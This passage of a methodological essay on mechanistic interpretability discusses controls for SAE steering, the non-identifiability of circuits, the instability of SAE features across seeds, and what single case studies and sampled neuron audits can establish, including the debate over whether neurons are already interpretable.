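These controls matter most when developers want to rely on an intervention. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether suppressing SAE features can stop a model from revealing personal data. They trained three models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer (three per model) and data type, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced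 the log-probability of the true data, then measured the effect of suppressing it on held-out data.

Seventeen of the 36 interventions seemed to work when judged by log-probability alone. Lee and colleagues then also required that the true data drop in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and that both effects be at least five times as large as those of random directions of matching size. Only one intervention passed, and only three passed with a required ratio of two instead of five.

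The fall from 17 to 1 reflects both requirements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random control, which is clearer in individual cases. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, for example, random directions had a larger effect on log-probability than the selected feature did for all four types of data.

The choice of random direction also matters. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the feature selected for names had a much larger effect than directions drawn at random from the whole activation space, but 14 of 20 other features from the same SAE had larger effects than the selected one. Features from the same SAE are a stricter baseline than fully random directions, which have little to do with how activations normally vary and so can be too easy to beat.

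The one success was the feature for names in a middle layer of Llama. Its effect was nearly 2,000 times that of the random directions, none of 20 other features had a comparable effect, and the model's scores on three benchmarks changed by at most a point. This case shows that an intervention can meet Lee and colleagues' criteria. They call it a positive control, but strictly speaking it isn't one, because they didn't know beforehand that the feature would work. The 35 failures apply only to the features tested, and a better way of choosing features might have found some that passed.

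The table gives the minimum tests for each method. Whether steering with SAE features works better than simpler methods is a separate question.

| Method | What a success supports | Minimum test | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on this component under this kind of ablation | A second kind of ablation, and ablation in groups | Backup components hide the effect, or general damage imitates it |
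| Activation patching | On inputs like these, the output depends on what differs between the two activations | A control pair with an irrelevant difference, and the share of answers that flip | An average hides large differences between inputs |
| Patching along a learned direction | This direction can control the output | New inputs, the whole component, and random weights | The patch opens a dormant route |
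| Circuit | The circuit reproduces the behaviour under the stated ablation | Separate tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality, with the spread across inputs | The score depends on the ablation as much as on the circuit |
| Alignment with an algorithm | The activations fit the algorithm under this type of map | A simple map, new inputs, a random network and a rival algorithm | The map carries out the algorithm itself |
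| Steering | This direction changes the behaviour at the strengths tested | Random and same-dictionary directions of equal size, several strengths, and checks for broken text | Any push of that size would have done the same |

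## Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

A circuit that passes the tests in that table may be one of many that would pass. Miller and colleagues found that the kind of ablation can change a circuit's score. Choices like this also affect which circuit a researcher finds, and so what the paper claims about the model.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list all the candidate explanations and count how many fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions. It treats an explanation as an algorithm together with the places in the network that carry out its steps. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

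Their main example is a network with two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either holds.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. They began with circuits, listing every possible sub-network, deleting everything outside it, and running what was left. Of these sub-networks, 85 got every answer right. They then went through each one layer by layer, looking for logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the activations of its neurons. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign the gates, or 45,543 interpretations in all. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 instead, which would still be too many to pick out one explanation.)

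They also worked in the other direction, starting from the two algorithms above and using the swap test from causal abstraction to look for neurons that could stand for the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated criteria allow only one, ignoring differences agreed not to matter. For example, Méloux and colleagues treated two interpretations as the same if they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. By this definition, the XOR explanation is not identifiable. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms.

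The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. Two working sub-networks may differ only by a connection that does nothing. The search also tested only whether a circuit is sufficient, and a test of necessity might have ruled some out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test, and Méloux and colleagues had already removed redundant ones.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might also have fewer. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

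Simplicity didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues accept that some purposes don't require a unique explanation. A researcher who only wants to change "are" to "is" can use any circuit that does so reliably. But a researcher who claims to have found the mechanism that produces the verb needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a conclusion about a real language model depends on the analyst's choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale argues that a circuit is useful for this documentation only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tool, would report something compatible.

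He tested this on GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task from the previous section, and varied seven choices:

- the objective used to find important connections
- the kind of ablation
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
- the metric that scores a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects which prompts to use

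Every option came from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

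Mahale's main measure is the *flip rate*, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 between three claims. The sum is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Two of these analyses would disagree 60% of the time. (The most common claim also has a 60% share here, but that is a coincidence.)

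In Mahale's study, claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses, which is close to the maximum of about 89% for nine possible claims. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale had set 80% of analyses as the lowest share that might justify filing a claim with a regulator.

The table shows how the flip rate changes when the analyses have more in common.

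| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Of the seven choices, the metric mattered most, and standardising the seed made almost no difference. But most of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes, which result from the other choices. The 27.1% is also an average over two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, while those with 2,000 or fewer led to different claims in roughly 34% to 58% of same-size pairs when the claim included size.

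Mahale *pre-registered* his analysis, meaning that he published the plan before the main run. The plan fixed the program that writes the claims and set a flip rate of 20% as the threshold for instability. He also drafted an abstract for each outcome. Pre-registration is especially important here because an analyst's choices could easily influence a study of how much analysts can influence a result. Mahale reports that one of his registered hypotheses failed, which was that the circuits would be no different from random ones.

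That comparison shows why circuit size matters. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the random ones had a flip rate of 67.7% and gave more consistent claims than the real ones. This happened because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so it always yields the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones were more consistent, so they do contain information about the model, though not enough to meet Mahale's standard.

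The study has one author and covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't yet run it when he published. The 52% of analyses that gave no claim were spread unevenly across metrics. Almost every analysis using one metric gave a claim, while 78% of those using another gave none, so about half of the claims came from a single metric.

A more serious problem is that some of the circuits barely do the task. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. If "right" means scoring the correct name above the other one, that is no better than guessing. A competent analyst would not report such a circuit, so the figures probably overstate how much competent analysts would disagree.

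The two most common claims could both be true, although Mahale also says that they contradict each other. Most of the "early layers, distributed" claims came from circuits with at least 5,000 connections, and a much smaller circuit in the late layers could be part of one of those larger circuits.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Two different circuits can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. Within this task, they changed only how common the tokens were. They extracted three circuits for each combination of model and type of token, for a total of 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

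The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens tended to be larger. These differences do not show that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections found only for one kind of token usually helped with the others too, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked. Repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits as well.

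Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that in six of these models the two rules used different components. The tests correctly found two mechanisms in all six. They could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, or a difference inside a single component.

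They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Many researchers keep every connection leaving a selected component, rather than only the connections the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

If Mahale's circuits are likewise interchangeable, his flip rate may reflect only which of many equivalent circuits a search happened to return. He replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, and that his do not. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 is chance level.

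This reply isn't decisive. Circuits that do no better than guessing may agree only by chance, whatever the full model does. For circuits that are right 95% of the time, kappa depends on the few prompts they get wrong and provides little evidence about how they get the others right. Swapping activations between the circuits that perform the task would be a better test.

However, the objection doesn't justify a claim about location. If many circuits in different layers perform the same computation equally well, finding one in the early layers doesn't establish that the model performs the computation there.

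### The dispute over group operations

Researchers can also disagree about how a network works when they study the same design and task. One such dispute concerns small networks that learn to combine reorderings of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a system of operations a group.

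In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and gets the answer from the product. They reported that the network's input weights contained the matrices and that its neurons computed the product. Two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Ablating the parts that should be essential under this account destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

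Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort the reorderings into sets called cosets. One coset contains every reordering that puts object 5 in first place. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and place hold is enough to identify the reordering. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case that involves only single numbers. They argued that the rest of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

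Stander and colleagues also tested their account by changing the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left it at 100%, as they had predicted. When they replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive, the network's error fell, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict.

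Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who replied to Makelov), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a set of points, and each reordering moves these points among themselves. A matrix can describe this movement, which explains what Chughtai and colleagues saw. A neuron that tracks one point responds the same way to every reordering that sends the point to the same place, and these reorderings form a coset.

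They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction. So the success of the interventions was only weak evidence for the coset account, although their failure could have counted against it.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test that turns an explanation into a program for proving a minimum accuracy. The program has to be faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, so it must use the explanation to take shortcuts. They trained 100 networks, and the coset account couldn't guarantee an accuracy above zero for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks.

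They found that many of these failures were networks that didn't fit their account. But a failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the researcher may have translated the explanation into a program badly. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats this work as having unified the matrix and coset accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies them differently, using approximate cosets, and also covers networks trained on modular addition. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* attributes the dispute to inconsistent methods and cites it as a reason for shared auditing standards. Inconsistent methods are only part of the explanation, since the setups were nearly identical and much of the evidence fitted both accounts. A test for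 which the two accounts predicted different results would have helped more than further evidence consistent with both.

### Features that change with the seed

Retraining a network can also change the findings. Chughtai and colleagues reported that the matrices their networks used varied with the random seed, so a description of one network might not fit the next. SAE features can change even when the model stays the same, because the SAE has its own random starting point.

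In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

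The unstable features mattered less, because removing them had little effect on the SAE's reconstruction of activations or on the model's predictions. Their labels described word fragments more often, and phrases less often, than the labels of stable features did. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%. A different SAE design almost eliminated unstable features but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

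However, the unstable features from one SAE together covered much the same *subspace* (a region defined by a limited number of independent directions) as those from another, so they weren't just noise. The SAEs had divided up the same region differently, much as two people can draw different grid lines on the same map. The same pattern appeared in an artificial example with 80 directions that had no special relationship and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

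Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable feature in a real model, and the percentages depend on the similarity threshold. But few features remained stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, so reappearance passed the random-network test that label scores fail.

If a "plural subject" feature appears in only one of ten SAEs, the researcher shouldn't present it as a basic unit of the model. The group of features around it may still contain reproducible information about grammatical number, and the researcher can test whether changing the whole group affects the verb form the model predicts.

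### What to vary and what to report

A study of subject-verb agreement could apply these lessons as follows:

- Before the main run, list the choices that a competent analyst could make differently, with the options for each, and fix the rule that turns a result into a claim.
- Vary the choices together, because standardising one may leave most of the disagreement in place.
- Set a minimum performance in advance, so that circuits that can't choose the verb don't count as rival explanations.
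- Report how many analyses were planned, how many failed and how many gave no claim, separately for each option.
- Report the flip rate, the share of the most common claim and the number of possible claims. For circuits, repeat these figures at equal size and compare them with random circuits.
- For circuits, list the connections that most runs select, and test whether the others do anything different.
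- For SAEs, train several with different seeds and report how often each important feature reappears.
- For a claim about how networks in general solve the task, train or obtain several networks.

Thirty combinations drawn at random from the list are enough, rather than thousands. They would estimate the share of analyses that support the most common claim to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to tell 41% from 80%. The results can also show how specific the claim should be. If 27 of the 30 analyses locate the choice of verb in late attention heads, but each identifies different heads, the paper can claim that the choice happens in the late layers and should present its own list of heads as one of several that fit.

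## What a single case study can establish

A case study examines a single instance closely, such as one neuron, one circuit or one prompt. It can be strong evidence that neural networks can do something but very weak evidence that they usually do it. If 27 of 30 analyses locate the choice of verb in a model's late attention heads, that conclusion no longer depends much on one analyst's choices, but it still covers only one behaviour in one model.

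### Existence, refutation and frequency

Suppose a researcher shows, with every test in the earlier tables, that a single attention head in Pythia-1B carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb. The result proves that a language model can use one head for this task, which is enough to refute any theory that says language models never do. It also suggests the testable hypothesis that other models have such a head.

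Finding one such head in Pythia-1B is almost no evidence of how common they are. Even if the researcher had picked the model at random from all language models, 95% of them could still lack such a head, because a random pick would then find one 5% of the time, which isn't rare enough to rule that out. Similarly, the study of the indirect object identification circuit proved that GPT-2 Small has backup heads, but not that most behaviours have backups.

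*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), an early study of sparse autoencoders, kept the two kinds of claim separate. It examined a few features in detail as an existence proof, and analyzed the whole dictionary to find out what a typical feature was like.

### The defence of the single patient

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind partly through the effects of brain damage, long debated the use of single cases. In 1986, Alfonso Caramazza argued that only single-patient studies support valid conclusions about normal cognition from impaired performance.

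His main objection to group studies was that averages can hide important differences between patients. Some people with brain damage can read familiar words aloud but not invented ones such as "blick". Others can read "blick" but mispronounce irregular words such as "yacht". Suppose one patient scores 90% on irregular words and 20% on invented ones, and another scores the reverse. Their average is 55% on both, which describes neither patient and hides the evidence that reading uses two routes. Grouping patients by diagnosis doesn't solve this, because people with the same diagnosis can have different underlying damage. To show that the damage is the same, a researcher would have to test each patient thoroughly, which amounts to doing a set of single-patient studies.

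The argument also applies well to neural networks. If five models use an early head to choose the verb and five use a late one, the average patching scores will suggest that every model relies partly on both.

But to generalise from one patient, Caramazza had to assume that healthy minds are all organised in the same way, and that damage removes something without the rest of the system reorganising itself. Critics, including David Caplan and Elizabeth Bates, defended group studies. A patient may have been unusual before the injury, or may have since found a new way to do the task. Researchers who see many patients and publish the most striking ones will sometimes publish a pattern that arose by chance.

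Because of backup heads, the assumption about damage can fail in neural networks, but researchers can at least compare the same network before and after an ablation. They can also test whether networks are organised alike by training the same design again. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

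Larger structures may carry over better from one network to another. For example, the account of group operations by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues held for nearly half of their networks. Caramazza's defence of single case studies is strongest when the claim is about the network under study. A claim about networks in general needs separate evidence that they are alike in the relevant way.

### The cat-and-car neuron

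An existence proof also requires the researcher to describe the case correctly. The best-known disputed example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

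Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time will explain little about the network. This was a main reason researchers developed sparse autoencoders.

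On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors had misread the neuron. He says that it detects a V shape, which is common to the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

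Describing the neuron as a V-shape detector is better than describing it as a mixture of cats and cars, because it also predicts responses to other objects. But almost any two objects have something in common, so a person who looks for a shared property will usually find one. In a stricter test, the researcher would write down predictions and then try untested V-shaped objects, along with cats and cars photographed so that no V is visible. If the neuron still responded to the cats without a V, "V-shape detector" would be an incomplete description, and the neuron might be a mixture.

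If Cammarata is right, the original case no longer proves that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. Other neurons may still do so, though the original case never showed that neurons usually do.

Some of the evidence for superposition was thin. *Zoom In* presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata writes that it was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw". He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. But the case against studying neurons also rested on wider surveys. When Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A new reading of one neuron in an image model can't explain that score, though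 Cammarata blames such results partly on weak tools.

His retraining experiment is stronger evidence than his rereading because he changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on a whole layer. He improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the improved version. He also reports that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly legible. However, these are all image models of one family, and the result depends on what he counts as easy to interpret.

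### From one neuron to most neurons

Cammarata also makes claims about language models, and for those he needs samples. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he examined a random sample of 500 using modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning.

The sampling error of a share p in a random sample of n is roughly

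1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.040

at the 95% level. The share for the whole model would therefore be between about 66% and 74%, if every judgement in the sample were correct. It makes almost no difference that the model has 307,200 neurons rather than 30,000, because the error depends on the size of the sample.

The judgements won't all be correct, though. Let t be the true share of neurons with one main meaning. Suppose the labeller recognises such a neuron with probability s, and wrongly finds one main meaning in a mixed neuron with probability f. The share that the labeller reports is then, on average,

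reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t).

If s is 0.95 and f is 0.30, a reported share of 70% means a true share of about 62%. If the labeller is stricter, with s at 0.85 and f at 0.05, the true share is about 81%. (These error rates are made up.) Both results lie outside the range of 66% to 74%, and a larger sample wouldn't help, because it reduces only the sampling error.

In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The difference between 1.7% and 70% doesn't measure progress, because the two figures use different criteria. The 2023 project measured how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, while the new count covers neurons that have one main meaning. A neuron could meet the new criterion but not the old one if its meaning is hard to put precisely into words.

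The most quoted figure comes from Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model. From what he calls preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. The estimate is therefore weaker than a claim that 90% of neurons have one main job. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and many of those could have a different job on each. The blogger thezvi, who calls the work good but overstated in some ways, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

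IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

One of those examples shows why people disagree. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this *recursive generalisation* and treats the later meanings as offshoots of the first. Someone who saw only the trained neuron could reasonably say that it responds to a letter pattern and to an unrelated phrase. Its training history explains how it came to respond to both, but whether that counts as one job depends on the definition.

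Cammarata accepts much of this. He writes that the share changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and that he included a number only because early reviewers wanted one. He considers the reason things share a neuron more important than the count. That is a fair reply for a working hypothesis, but it means the 90% figure can't settle a dispute about how many neurons are polysemantic.

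Researchers could estimate f with a null baseline, by mixing the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and giving them to the labeller as if they came from one neuron. If the labeller finds one main job in 30% of these mixtures, f is about 0.30 for mixtures of that kind, and the researchers can correct the reported share. If it does so in only 3%, the complaint about loose definitions is much weaker.

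### Many neurons, one model

Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many experts, which are blocks of neurons.

For each token, the study set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. It then grouped each neuron's important activations by which parts of the network cause them and which use them. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. Defining a neuron's job this way is firmer than judging whether texts look alike, because it depends on what the neuron does in the network.

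Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, which is the easy version of the test. In a harder task, a model could use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

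The paper's conclusion is more moderate than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which reports work done at Anthropic, supports the same general view by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. This single case proves that unrelated inputs don't always mean unrelated effects on the output. To estimate how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, Shone and Dunlap used a sample, and found that it happened in about 1% of cases or fewer. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different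 times.

The companion paper examined many neurons, but its sparsity result comes from one model, so it is still a case study as evidence about language models in general. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how few neurons it could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

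The share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number needed rose in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
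|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of this increase may come from the rule itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute allowance.

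The group also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a single clear role. The results also show that a complete account of one prediction may get longer as models grow, even if each part is readable. inneratom-ai says it will test the 90% claim in a separate labelling study.

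The table sets out what each step in the dispute rests on.

| Claim | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 detects V shapes | One neuron | Can't show how common mixed neurons are |
| Better architecture makes deep layers readable | Retrained versions of one image model | One family of models |
| About 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning | Random sample of 500 neurons | One model, and unknown labelling error |
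| Roughly 90% of Qwen3-32B's poles have one main job | Preliminary audits | One model, and a loose definition |
| Weak activations matter little | Expert neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One model, with the shared expert left out |
| Larger models need a smaller share of neurons but more of them | 23 models | Measures sparsity, not meaning |

The texts used in a case study are also a sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions come from, and proposes harder ones, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. If a study aims to anticipate dangerous behaviour, ordinary text may contain few of the situations that matter.

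The Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda, who thinks researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A high average share doesn't provide that guarantee. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and the 2% that nobody yet understands amounts to more than 60,000 poles.

### Chosen examples and random ones

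Many papers present a few hand-picked examples. These can show that something exists and teach readers what a method produces, but they don't show how often the method works. If researchers report only their best results, a method that works on one input in fifty can look as good as one that works on most inputs. Over time, this selective reporting also leads researchers to favor methods for their best cases, while a safety check needs methods that work in average or even the worst cases.

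*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's *circuit tracing* study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a useful example because it reports how often the method worked. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute built from features, then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on a given prompt. One of the published case studies is of the model planning a rhyme before writing the line. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were among these successes.

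The case studies can be correct even though most graphs were unreadable. If the rhyme experiment was sound, the model did plan that rhyme. But a reader who saw only the successes might expect a graph of a new prompt to be informative, when three in four of the graphs researchers tried were not. The success rate in everyday use could also differ, because researchers' prompts aren't a random sample of what people ask a chatbot.

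Selection can also make each success less credible. Suppose a method produces a neat but false story on 5 of every 100 prompts. If 25 of the 100 graphs look satisfying, one in five of those is false, compared with one in sixteen if 80 look satisfying. The false stories look as satisfying as the true ones, so researchers have to test each satisfying story by changing the activations.

Random selection solves much of this, but small random samples prove less than they seem to. Suppose a researcher draws 20 features at random and finds that the label is right for every one. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)²⁰. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level solves

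(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

Twenty successes in twenty cases are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 15% here. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that few neurons are active at a time. It reports that each of 20 sampled neurons responded to a specific, recognisable concept, such as planning verbs or loud noises. If the 20 were drawn at random, up to 14% of the model's neurons could still fail the same inspection.

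The paper also tested machine-written descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons on held-out examples. Their average accuracy was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. This sample is larger, but the average doesn't show how many descriptions failed. Every description might be right about 87% of the time, or 73% might be perfect and the other 27% no better than guessing. Reporting the distribution of accuracy over the 100 neurons would distinguish these possibilities.

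A study of the lamps could follow the same rule by adding one sentence beside its example. If the researchers traced the choice of verb on 90 randomly drawn sentences, got a clear result on 23, and show the clearest of those, they should report all three facts there.

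## When agreement between methods strengthens a conclusion

If researchers trace the choice of verb in 23 sentences to certain attention heads, and a second method identifies the same heads, they can be more confident that those heads matter. How much more confident depends on whether both methods could have gone wrong for the same reason.

*Triangulation* means checking a conclusion with methods that have different weaknesses. The idea is much older than interpretability. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method.

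Agreement between methods better supports a conclusion about a property when the agreement is specific to that property. Suppose researchers use probes and patching to score every attention head for grammatical number and for tense. The probe and patching scores for number have a correlation of 0.5, but the probe scores for number and for tense have a correlation of 0.7. The agreement between the methods may then have little to do with number, since both may simply give high scores to heads in late layers.

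The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result deserves more trust when several independent ways of detecting it agree, but warned that methods can seem independent when they are not. In 2018 Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith added that repeating a study can repeat its bias. They recommended combining approaches whose biases have different sources and, ideally, push in opposite directions. Ablation and patching along a learned direction come close to this. Ablation tends to understate a component's role because backup components take over, while patching can overstate it by activating a dormant pathway. If both find a large effect, neither bias explains the agreement.

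### How much a second positive result adds

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the claim is false

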